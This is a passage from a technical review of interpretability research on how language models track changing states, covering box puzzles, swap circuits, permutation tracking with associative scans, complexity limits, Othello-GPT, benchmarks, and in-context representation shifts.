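A move combines the two operations. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" leaves a remove tag at "apple" and an exist tag at the "1", and erasing either tag changed CodeLlama-13B's answers in the expected way. If the remove tag suppresses the apple everywhere, it should also suppress it in Box 1, but the exist tag presumably outweighs it there. Tang and colleagues could not find the heads that carry the remove tag's effect to the answer, so they can't say how the two tags combine.

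The drop in ranking also appeared in most of the other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested. Some of these, such as Llama-2-13B, were not pretrained on code, so the shortcut probably doesn't come from learning to program.

### Three mistakes that the tag predicts

If removal applies to every box, there should be stories that expose it. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories for each of three cases:

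- **Wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Two of a kind.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and someone removes the pill from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
- **Return.** Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out and how many of those mistakes the researchers corrected by erasing the remove tag at the best single layer.

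| Case | CodeLlama-13B: mistakes | Corrected | Llama-3.1-70B: mistakes | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two of a kind | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Return | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The wrong-box stories probably make the problem look worse than it is. A reader told to remove the hat from a box that doesn't contain it might assume that the writer got the box number wrong and wanted the hat gone. The stories with two pills don't have this ambiguity. Erasing the tag in those stories corrected about three quarters of the mistakes in both models, which is good evidence that the tag caused most of them.

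Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama-13B much less when the peach was put back. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to work out that the "put" came after the "remove", and erasing a tag doesn't provide that order. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this mistake, so its 50% is based on only about three stories. The larger model must have some way to track order, and it is also better at confining a removal to one box. Even in smaller models, the removed object's score fell most for its own box, so there is probably a weaker, box-specific mechanism alongside the global one.

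### Swapping two boxes

A swap such as "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" changes two boxes without naming any object, so the sentence has no object word that could carry a tag. Oh and Demberg tested whether the model writes the new pairs as soon as it has read the swap (a *global state update*) or keeps the old pairs and changes how it reads them (*retrieval conditioned rebinding*). Under rebinding, a swap gives the model a reading rule, $\rho_{i,j}$, which exchanges the tags $i$ and $j$ and leaves every other tag unchanged. R, S and T have the tags 0, 1 and 2, so this swap gives $\rho_{0,1}$. With this rule, the answer for R is the sock, the answer for S is the rabbit, and the answer for T is still the toy.

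Oh and Demberg first traced the information through Gemma-2-9B by copying activations between stories. In the later layers, information about the sock went straight from its first mention to the final colon. Information about the boxes appeared after the swap sentence and then moved towards the colon. If the model had written "R–sock" at the swap, information about the sock should also have passed through those later tokens.

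They also replaced the vector at the full stop after the swap with the one from a story with different pairings, then asked about R, S and T in turn. This had a limited effect, and only on the box that the original question was about. Replacing the vector at the final colon had a stronger effect for all three boxes, but that alone is little help in choosing between the two accounts, because both require the answer to reach the colon. It is more informative that the vector at the full stop did not carry all three answers. The pattern was the same with five boxes and an extra, distracting swap.

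### The heads that apply the swap

Path patching narrowed the mechanism in Gemma-2-9B to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. With only these heads active, it ranked the right object first 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size, which is about what guessing among three objects would give. Oh and Demberg sort the 38 heads by what they seem to do:

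| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Swap position transmitter | 1 | Passes on which box was part of the swap |
| Position updater | 9 | Attend to the box that now matters |
| Dereferencer | 17 | Bring that box's tag to the final colon |
| Answer retriever | 11 | Attend to "sock" and copy it |

To check the role of each group of heads, the researchers took the attention patterns from the variant puzzle that lists Box S first and imposed them on one group at a time in the original puzzle. If a group determines an address, the answer should shift towards "rabbit". Imposing the patterns on the dereferencers raised the score of "rabbit" by 6.79. In a control where only the objects differed, the score of the other story's object rose by 0.26. These heads therefore determine where the model attends and don't carry the object itself.

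The other three models also had compact circuits. In Gemma-3-12B, 83 of 768 heads reached 91%, compared with 100% for the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 40 of 1,024 heads reached 84%, compared with 99% for the full model. In Llama-3.2-3B, 42 of 672 heads matched the full model's 71%.

The models differ in how the dereferencers find the right tag. If a head compares a tag in its query with tags in the keys, changing either should redirect its attention, and changing both in the same way should have no net effect. Oh and Demberg steered the queries, the keys or both, and measured how often the head's strongest attention switched to the other tag.

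| Model | Random change | Query | Keys | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6% | 47% | 31% | 12% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 4% | 14% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | 1% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 6% | 36% | 27% |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as predicted. In the Llama models, changing the queries does almost nothing, and changing both has about the same effect as changing the keys. Oh and Demberg describe these results as a difference between the two families, with matching in Gemma and a reliance on keys in Llama. But only Gemma-2-9B shows matching clearly, since the effects in Gemma-3-12B are barely larger than those of a random change. The Llama models may also encode the tag in their queries in a way that an average difference between vectors doesn't capture.

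A single swap is also the easiest case for the reading rule, because it is its own inverse. Suppose R and S trade first, and then S and T. The rabbit goes from R to S and then to T. To answer a question about T from the original records, the model has to apply the latest swap first. Then $\rho_{1,2}$ turns 2 into 1, and $\rho_{0,1}$ turns 1 into 0, the rabbit. If the model applies the swaps in the order of the text, $\rho_{0,1}$ leaves 2 alone and $\rho_{1,2}$ turns it into 1, which wrongly gives the sock. Oh and Demberg's second swap was only a distractor, so their experiments don't show whether the heads can chain swaps.

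### Could the experiments have missed a running state?

Tang and colleagues looked for a record of all the boxes in a single vector. A model could also spread a running state over many tokens, storing each box's current contents at the latest sentence about that box. This would be nearly as useful, because an attention head looking up a box would need to attend only to that sentence.

They also tested this with probes at the box numbers in the operation sentences. In the example above, after the apple moves to Box 1, a probe at the "1" in that sentence should find the peach, the watch and the apple. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%.

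This counts against a spread-out record, but the probes read only the last layer. The remove tag was clearest around layers 5 to 10, so the probes could have missed an updated list at similar depths. Tang and colleagues covered part of this gap with another test. They used the same kind of probe that had found the remove tag, but trained it to predict, at each box number, the status of every object and box mentioned so far. These probes scored close to chance. Probes can therefore read the tag for the current sentence, but not the tags from earlier ones.

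A further weakness is that the global and local probes all used stories without worked examples. Llama-3.1-70B was right 28.8% of the time after one change without examples, compared with 91.3% with them. A model that does the task poorly may not build the representation it needs to do it well. Tang and colleagues also found that, without examples, a removal in CodeLlama-13B also affected objects in boxes close to the one in question, and that two examples made most of this effect disappear.

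All of these probes are also linear. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, show that even nonlinear probes can miss information that a model uses. They studied eight models with up to about 70 billion parameters in dialogues where a user asks an assistant to find things such as hotels. In some dialogues, the user changes a requirement. Just before the model acted, probes identified which of two values was current with only 51% to 59% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Nonlinear probes did no better. Yet when a probe was wrong, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and the two models with about 70 billion parameters still chose the current value 76% to 82% of the time.

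One explanation is that the model hadn't yet worked out the current value at the token the probe read. Another result from the same study fits this. When a user had stated a value three turns earlier, the probe recovered it from the vector just before the model acted only 18% to 31% of the time. When Dokme and Heck supplied the start of the model's output, up to the name of the requirement, such as "area", the probe recovered the value at that token 62% to 94% of the time. But the models had already gathered some information at the earlier point, including the topic of the search and which requirements the user had set. They seem to keep a rough outline of the conversation up to date and fetch the details when needed.

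### What the swap sentence stores

One way around the limits of probes is to test whether the model itself can read what it has stored. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, ran models on box stories and blocked the question from attending to any sentence that stated a box's contents. The question could still attend to the swap sentence, such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", which names no object, so any correct answer had to come from the keys and values the model had saved at that sentence.

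Ordinary Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B never answered correctly, and Mistral-7B did so at most 6% of the time. Wu and Shomali then trained a small set of extra weights that were active only at the question and answer, which left the saved keys and values unchanged. With these weights, all three models answered between 75% and 100% of the questions correctly. With weights trained on the same stories but without the blocking, they answered at most 25% correctly.

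So the swap sentence does contain information about the objects before the question arrives, although the models hardly use it to answer. Further experiments with short programs suggest that the models don't keep a running state. In a program with four variables and the line `a = b + 1`, the trained weights could recover the values of `a` and `b` from that line, but not those of the two variables it doesn't mention. The line stored the value of `b`, and the model added the 1 only when asked about `a`. When a program had a comment line after a swap, the trained weights could recover almost nothing from that line, even though the model had read the entire program by then.

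In the box puzzle, a record of this kind at the swap sentence would cover only R and S, while a running state would also include T and carry all three forward.

Untrained models use the record mainly to find which variable to read. In one program, `a` is 14, `b` is 18, `c` is 20 and `d` is 11, and the line `a = b + 1` makes the answer 19. Wu and Shomali replaced the saved keys and values for that line with those from a program that has the same starting numbers but the line `a = c + 1`. Llama-3.1-8B then gave the answer that fits the replacement line, 21 in this example, in 64% of cases, compared with 0.8% without the replacement. It never gave that answer when they also hid the line `c = 20`, because the stored record had directed the model to `c` and the model took the number from there.

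They also transplanted a saved swap line between programs whose variables had different values. If the line stored the result of the swap, the model should give the result from the program the line came from. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 1.3% of its answers, and in 82% it applied the swap to the values still available in the current program. This is some of the best evidence for query-time assembly, because the transplant covers every token of the swap line at every layer and doesn't depend on a probe.

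Wu and Shomali point out that the additional weights may compute something from the saved vectors instead of reading a value already there. Weights trained on three box operations also failed on a fourth in all 256 attempts. Every program and box story contained a single change, so the study doesn't show what a model stores after several changes in a row.

*Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) comes closest to finding a model that updates what it has stored as it reads. It tested Qwen3, Ministral-3 and Gemma-4 on sentences that tie one thing to the state of another without naming the value, for example by linking two registers. It then removed access to the original value and checked whether the models, with no additional training, could still answer from the linking sentence. Qwen3 was right 94% of the time with one wording but 52% of the time with another that meant the same, although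 it answered perfectly with both when it had the full text. None of the 16 wordings worked reliably in all three models.

These models can therefore pass a value forward and use the copy later, which Wu and Shomali's models hardly did. But each sentence concerned a single value, and a system that kept a whole situation up to date would not depend so heavily on the choice of verb. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also found little sign of a lasting record in Qwen and Pythia. Its texts gave each of two objects one colour in reality and another in a painting. At one object's token, that object's colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other object's, and the difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler.

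### Old values that stay available

A model that assembles its answer only when it reaches the question leaves old records in place, so it can answer with an outdated value. Guo and colleagues repeatedly changed the value of one variable and then asked Qwen2.5-7B for the latest. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. The model was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without changes, so length alone doesn't explain the mistakes. In dialogues about preferences, its attention at the answer was also more focused on old values when the answer was wrong than when it was correct.

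A related experiment shows that later text can still affect whether a model uses an update it has already read. In failed cases from Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention key at the latest update with one from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came in between, including another mention of the old value. Such a mention should matter less if the model had replaced the old value with the new one, though a reader could also take some of these mentions as a return to the old preference.

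Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer models are far better at these tasks. When 256 earlier values came before the current one, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly, while GPT-4o gave an old value 32 times. Some models released in 2026 still struggled with complicated histories. After 2,048 operations in warehouse and software logs, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the text stated the current state, so the difficulty was in working it out from the history.

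Researchers can't inspect the activations of these closed models, and the models write out long reasoning before they answer, so their scores don't show whether they update anything silently. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested silent updating separately from written reasoning, using sequences of events that each rearrange five items. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.5-0.8B gave the right arrangement in 296 of 299 cases after one event, but in only 2 of 299 after two. The larger Qwen3.8-27B was right in 3 of 100 cases after two events, and its usual error was to repeat the latest event as if it were the whole result. When it wrote out its steps, it got 96 of 100 right.

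The 0.8B model had recorded what each event did, but did not combine even two events by itself. A small classifier trained on its activations read every event correctly in 299 sequences of 43,687 events each, and an ordinary program could then combine them. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all five documents in which people swapped rooms 1,000 times. Sonnet typically wrote about 27,700 tokens of reasoning to do so.

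Even when models write out their reasoning, they don't always update the whole situation after each event. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that in problems where people moved by a given number of places, models tended to add up only one person's moves, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. This works because each person's position depends only on their own moves. In problems where people swapped places, the answer could depend on swaps between others, and the weaker models failed to update the positions coherently.

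## Can a transformer compute a running state, and when does it do so?

General-purpose language models mostly keep their old records and combine them when asked a question. This could be a limit of the transformer architecture or a result of training on ordinary text. To find out, researchers have trained transformers on long series of changes and little else. Small transformers trained this way can work out the complete current state after every change, but they don't do it by revising the previous state one change at a time.

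### Why researchers shuffle objects

In the standard task, a model follows a row of objects through a series of shuffles, or *permutations*. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write each permutation as a single token. For example, 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects and leaves the other three in place. Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders, and the model has to output the current order after each shuffle.

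The task can stand in for many others because of a theorem that the computer scientist David Barrington published in 1986. He showed how to translate every problem in a class called $\mathrm{NC}^1$ into a series of permutations of five objects. The class includes evaluating a logical formula and following any machine with a fixed number of possible states. A box puzzle with a fixed set of boxes and objects is such a machine, because there are a limited number of ways to fill the boxes. A circuit of two-input gates can solve the problems in $\mathrm{NC}^1$ if its depth, the number of gates in a row, grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

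A second class, $\mathrm{TC}^0$, allows only a fixed depth, however long the input is. Its gates are more powerful, because each can take any number of inputs and test whether enough of them are on. An attention head can similarly read every earlier token at once. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision provably can't solve any problem outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ in a single pass.

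Most theorists expect that tracking five shuffled objects lies outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for sequences of every length unless it writes out intermediate steps. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes proving strong limits on $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits as a central open problem. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, still treat the difference between $\mathrm{TC}^0$ and $\mathrm{NC}^1$, a class that contains this task, as an assumption.

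The problem is easier with three objects because counting is enough. A model has to track whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even and how far the row has rotated, counting rotations in reverse after an odd number of swaps. An attention layer can add up these counts over the whole sequence at once. This kind of counting also works for four objects, but not for five.

### Eight swaps in three rounds

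The theory concerns sequences of unlimited length. For sequences of a given length, a transformer needs far fewer layers than one per change. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length is always enough. The method, an *associative scan*, combines changes with each other before applying them to any objects.

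Suppose Box P contains a pear, Q a quilt, R a rabbit, S a sock and T a toy. Someone then makes eight swaps in this order: P and Q, Q and R, R and S, S and T, P and T, Q and S, R and T, P and R. Applying them one at a time takes eight steps. The scan instead combines consecutive swaps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and the fours into a single change. The table shows where each combined change moves the contents of each box.

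| Round | Swaps | From P | From Q | From R | From S | From T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | R | P | Q | S | T |
| 1 | 3–4 | P | Q | T | R | S |
| 1 | 5–6 | T | S | R | Q | P |
| 1 | 7–8 | R | Q | T | S | P |
| 2 | 1–4 | T | P | Q | R | S |
| 2 | 5–8 | P | S | T | Q | R |
| 3 | 1–8 | R | P | S | T | Q |

Following each box through the two rows of round 2 gives the last row. Swaps 1–4 send the contents of P to T, and swaps 5–8 send the contents of T to R, so the pear ends up in R. The quilt ends up in P, the rabbit in S, the sock in T and the toy in Q, as they would after eight separate steps. The four combinations in round 1 don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them in the same layer. A hundred changes take seven rounds, and a thousand take ten.

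The intermediate records are combined changes, not successive states. The row for swaps 5–8 gives the destination of whatever is in Q after the fourth swap, without recording that this is the rabbit. In a transformer, the token for the eighth swap would hold the combined change for swaps 7–8 after one round, 5–8 after two and 1–8 after three. Li, Guo and Andreas write the content of token $t$ after round $\ell$ as

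$$h_{t,\ell}=a_{t-2^{\ell}+1}\cdots a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the change at token $t$. At no point does the last token contain the state after the sixth or seventh swap. A probe that looked there for a series of outdated states, as the layer-by-layer account predicts, would not find them.

The model runs the same procedure at all the other tokens at the same time. By the top layers, the token for the fourth swap contains the state after four swaps, the token for the fifth contains the state after five, and so on. The model therefore has a complete, current record at every event, as the running-state hypothesis requires. But it computes each record from the changes rather than by updating the previous token's record.

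### How many layers this takes in practice

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$ layers can follow $n$ changes in any system with a fixed number of states. By this formula, a 32-layer transformer could handle 64 changes and an 80-layer one about 262,000. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

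To see what transformers learn in practice, they trained them on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations of five objects. They used only the permutations that take an even number of swaps, which are as hard to track as the full set. For each model size, they recorded the longest sequence at which the best model was at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of this length required 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the proof. Making the layers wider helped much less. With six layers, doubling the width increased the length by only about seven permutations.

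Training doesn't always find the shallowest solution, though. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, found that transformers needed more layers for longer sequences even for a system that a fixed number of layers can handle in theory. The line between $\mathrm{TC}^0$ and $\mathrm{NC}^1$ is therefore a poor guide to which short problems will be easy for a trained model.

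### Four algorithms and the two that models learned

Li, Guo and Andreas compared four ways in which a transformer could track permutations:

- The **sequential** algorithm applies one permutation per layer.
- The **parallel** algorithm computes the whole result within a fixed number of layers, by counting. In theory this works for three objects but probably not for five.
- The **associative** algorithm is the scan described above.
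- The **parity-associative** algorithm first determines *parity*, meaning whether the final order takes an odd or an even number of swaps to reach. It then uses a scan to work out the rest.

After eight swaps, the order must have even parity, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders, including the one where only the pear and the quilt have traded places.

The team worked out what probes and patching should show for each algorithm. The probes predict the current state, or just its parity, from the vector at each token. For patching, the researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence and ran the model on the result. They then restored the original activations at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to some token, and checked whether the original answer came back. Restoring a short stretch is enough if later layers still read from it, but not if the information has already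 moved to later tokens.

| Algorithm | States that a probe can read | Shortest restored stretch that brings back the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Increase by a fixed amount per layer | Grows by one token per layer |
| Parallel | All appear at the same early layer | One token up to that layer, then the whole sequence |
| Associative | Double with each layer | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Double with each layer, but parity is readable early | A doubling stretch restores about half of the effect, and the rest needs the whole sequence |

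Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. Some of the trained models matched the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one, in both the probing and the patching. The sequential pattern never appeared, which is unsurprising because it would need about 100 layers and this model has 12. The parallel pattern didn't appear either, even with three objects, where it is possible in theory.

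Attention patterns gave further support. Parity-associative models had heads in early layers that attended mainly to odd permutations, which is necessary for counting them. Associative models had no such heads, and their attention formed a rough tree that reached further back with each layer.

Still, the researchers describe the patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence. A model that follows the associative algorithm must show the associative pattern, but another method might produce it too. How the parity-associative models work is especially unclear, because different runs seemed to represent the information beyond parity in different ways, perhaps partly by memorisation.

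### Longer sequences and the effect of training

Both types of model were almost perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences, then failed abruptly. Associative models generally did better on longer sequences. In parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate at greater lengths than the full state did, so at some lengths the model could still narrow the possible orders to the correct half but could not identify the right one. In associative models, accuracy on both dropped sharply at the same length.

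The team lengthened the training sequences in stages, from 10 permutations to 25, 50 and 100. Every model mastered the 25-permutation stage. After that stage, the associative models could already handle 50 permutations, but the parity-associative models could not. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found a related weakness in transformers, which learned largely separate solutions for different sequence lengths. A person can follow an eleventh swap in the same way as the first ten, but a network that combines changes in a tree needs another level once the sequence is too long for the tree.

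The algorithm a model learned depended little on its size and partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could change the outcome. GPT-2 models learned the associative and parity-associative algorithms about equally often. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

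A preliminary training task could also determine which state-tracking algorithm a model learned, even when the final task and its data were the same. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models that first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents, where some permutations tended to occur together, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on documents of random permutations had no effect.

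### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known example of a model that computes a state comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, which named only the squares where players put their discs. The model was given neither the board nor the rules.

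The model, called Othello-GPT, almost always predicted legal moves. A small nonlinear probe could read the board from its activations, with an error rate of 1.7% per square. The researchers then used the probe to edit the activations, for example to turn a black disc white. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced it. This is strong evidence that the model uses the board state to choose its moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a linear probe also works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white.

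The later dispute is about how the model computes this board. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Can, 2024) argues that it combines many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, a rule might mark one square as flipped if a player has just moved to a particular nearby square and certain squares between them are occupied. On this view, the model has no general procedure for flipping a line of discs anywhere on the board.

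A collection of local rules can still produce an accurate board, so this doesn't contradict the editing experiments. The model has eight layers and games run up to 60 moves, so it can't be replaying the game at one move per layer and must use some kind of shortcut. The difference between local rules and a general procedure matters most for positions that are rare in training, where the procedure would still work but a local rule might be missing. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tested whether Othello models treat different move sequences alike when they lead to the same board. A model trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games, which cover far fewer kinds of positions, did poorly.

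### More states and more changes

How accurately models track a system as it grows depends on how much the text reveals about its state. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) tested three families of small models (TinyStories, GPT-2 and Pythia), with 8 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on systems with different numbers of states and changes. In a task about objects in boxes, larger models did better, and accuracy fell with more boxes and moves.

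In a more abstract task, the model reads a path through a system of lettered states. For example, the path might start at state a, move to b by action M and return to a by action K. If the next action is M again, the model has to answer b. Accuracy fell as the number of states grew, but it generally rose with the number of changes. A longer path through the same few states repeats itself more, so the answer is more likely to be available to copy, as in the example, where the text has already shown that M leads from a to b. If the models were updating a state instead, accuracy would probably fall with more changes, because each update could introduce an error.

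Patching supported the same conclusion. The models did not reliably combine the current state and the action at the last token, and Li, Raman and colleagues conclude that the models were probably matching patterns. In the box task, the most important heads in GPT-2 XL attended to the destination in the last sentence where the object was moved. This gives the right answer without keeping a record of anything else. Larger models may therefore score better on such tasks because they are better at finding the right sentence.

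Petty and colleagues built a benchmark, StateBench, that makes this harder to do. It has four levels:

- Variables keep their first value.
- Variables receive new values.
- Variables change by an amount added to their current value.
- Variables swap values with each other.

Two pretrained Olmo 3 models with seven billion parameters did well when values never changed and were about 90% accurate when variables were assigned new values. They performed at chance at every length tested when variables swapped values. Models also did much worse on the same sequence of changes when it was written as a series of spreadsheet edits than when it was in a layout common in long-text tests.

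Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models handled the first two levels well. On the other two, they fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. Lee reran part of the benchmark with a limit of 16,384 output tokens and found that some of these failures come from running out of output tokens. On additions with 32,000 tokens of input, Claude Opus 5.5 finished only 17 of 30 problems, but got all 17 right. GPT-6 Sol finished 28 and got one right, so the output limit doesn't explain its errors.

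### Why it helps to write the steps out

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* why a transformer can't simply revise a state as it reads. The model computes each new state from the previous state and the change, so the new state has to be in a higher layer than the previous one. With each change the state moves up, until no layers are left. Lower layers at later tokens can't use it, because information never flows from a higher layer to a lower one within a single pass.

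Writing the state out removes this obstacle. In the box example, a model could write after the fourth swap that P has the quilt, Q the rabbit, R the sock, S the toy and T the pear. Those words then pass through the network from the first layer. To handle the fifth swap, between P and T, the model only has to exchange the quilt and the pear, and it can use all its layers. A long sequence becomes a series of short problems, each starting from a state the model can look up.

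The number of written steps has to grow with the length of the sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if it grows only logarithmically with length, the model stays within $\mathrm{TC}^0$, but if it grows in proportion to length, a transformer can track the state of any system with a fixed number of states. Writing out steps is therefore less efficient than adding layers, but it works on an existing model.

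Liu and colleagues also found that transformers trained on written intermediate states learn a step-by-step solution. This solution avoids some of the weaknesses of the shortcuts that transformers learn when they have to answer directly. Those shortcuts often fail on sequences of unfamiliar length.

Written steps can go wrong too. In Lee's tests, Qwen3.8-27B almost always failed to combine two permutations without writing out its reasoning. With written reasoning, it got every sequence of 8, 16 or 32 permutations right, using about 240 tokens per permutation. At 64 permutations, the final state was right in 24 of 25 cases. At 256, only one of four runs had every intermediate state right. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so errors carry forward and longer sequences need more reliable steps.

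The model also has to use what it has written. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to choose a number for a guessing game. It wrote in its reasoning that it had chosen 42, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

Showing the state only now and then in a text may not be enough, either. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned permutation tracking into records of running code, which mix changes to variables with printed values. Transformers still failed to learn the task, while some recurrent networks, which pass a state from each token to the next, succeeded. The printed values probably help a transformer only if it has little to compute between them.

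### Why general models rarely compute states silently

The transformers that learned to track permutations were trained to give the correct state after every permutation, both in Li, Guo and Andreas's work and in Merrill and Sabharwal's. Predicting ordinary text almost never requires this. After a sentence about a swap, the next word seldom depends on the contents of every box, so a model gains little from working them all out.

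Results from StateBench fit this explanation. Petty and colleagues trained transformers with 275 million parameters on sequences of changes followed by the final state, without the intermediate states. These models did not fully learn to track swaps, even at the lengths they had trained on. However, the sequences had up to 256 changes and 16 variables, so the task was also harder in other ways.

Othello-GPT shows that training can encourage a model to track state even without state labels. The model was trained only on moves, but which moves are legal depends on discs all over the board, so tracking the board's state helps with every prediction.

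Another difference is whether the text names the answer. In a box story, the word "rabbit" is in the text, and an attention head can copy it from there. A permutation such as 42315 names no object, and a list of Othello moves doesn't give the colour of the discs, so copying is not enough and the model has to compute something. This can't be the whole explanation, because "Swap the contents of Box R and Box S" doesn't name an object either, and the pretrained models tested on such sentences still went back to the original records, which is easy enough with only one swap to apply.

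General models also seem unable to track longer series of changes without writing out the steps, even when a task requires it. The Olmo models performed at chance on swaps, and Qwen3.8-27B couldn't combine two permutations. These models therefore don't assemble answers at query time merely because it is more efficient than keeping a running state. Pythia-160M, a far smaller model, learned to track 100 permutations after fine-tuning, so the architecture isn't the obstacle at these lengths. The general models more likely lack the necessary training.

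One thing the models may lack is a way to apply such a method to ordinary sentences. In the permutation experiments, each change is a single token that can be combined directly with its neighbour. A story may take a dozen words to describe a change, so the model first has to work out what happened. The strong effect of format in StateBench suggests that this difference matters. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the associative algorithm for situations described in natural language.

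Training two copies of a model on the same stories could separate these explanations. One copy would be asked about every box after each event, and the other about a single box at the end. If the demands of the training task are the main cause, only the first copy should learn to store the complete state as it reads.

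## Does context change the meaning encoded in a representation?

If a text keeps placing "apple" next to "sand", a model may begin to represent the two words as similar, even though they were largely unrelated in its training data. Representations shift this way in several open models. It is less clear whether the models use the new arrangement or whether it only reflects which words occurred together.

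### Words on a grid

In an experiment by Park and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B reads a random walk, such as "apple bird milk sand sun", over 16 words placed randomly on a grid. Each word in the walk is directly above, below or beside the previous one on the grid. The model's accuracy at each point is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours.

The researchers averaged each word's recent vectors at layer 26 of 32 and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, the words formed a slightly distorted grid, with neighbours close together. The same happened with words arranged in a ring, where the text listed random pairs of neighbours. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were fairly close, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26, they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had placed them. Llama-3.2-1B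 and two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

Context can add a new relation between words without removing their ordinary one. Language models already represent the days of the week in a circle, so Park and colleagues arranged the days on a ring in a shuffled order. The usual circle remained in the two directions along which the days' vectors varied most, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first but switched to the new order after enough examples. A model can therefore act on a new relation while the old one still accounts for most of the differences between the vectors.

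### Measuring how well the vectors fit

A plot shows only two of several thousand dimensions, so Park and colleagues also calculated the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between neighbouring words. A low value means that neighbours are close together. The value would also be zero if every word had the same vector, and it changes if all the vectors grow or shrink. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words:

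$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the text places three words, A, B and C, on a line, so that B is a neighbour of both A and C, but A and C are not neighbours. To keep the arithmetic simple, each vector is a single number. The middle columns give the squared distances.

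| Positions of A, B, C | A–B | B–C | A–C | Normalised energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 1 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 25/26 ≈ 0.96 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |

In the first row, A is closest to C, the wrong word. In the second row, the positions match the line. Three words at equal distances from each other would score 2/3, because two of the three pairs are neighbours. On the four-by-four grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbours, so equally distant vectors would score 0.2, and a perfect flat grid would score about 0.04.

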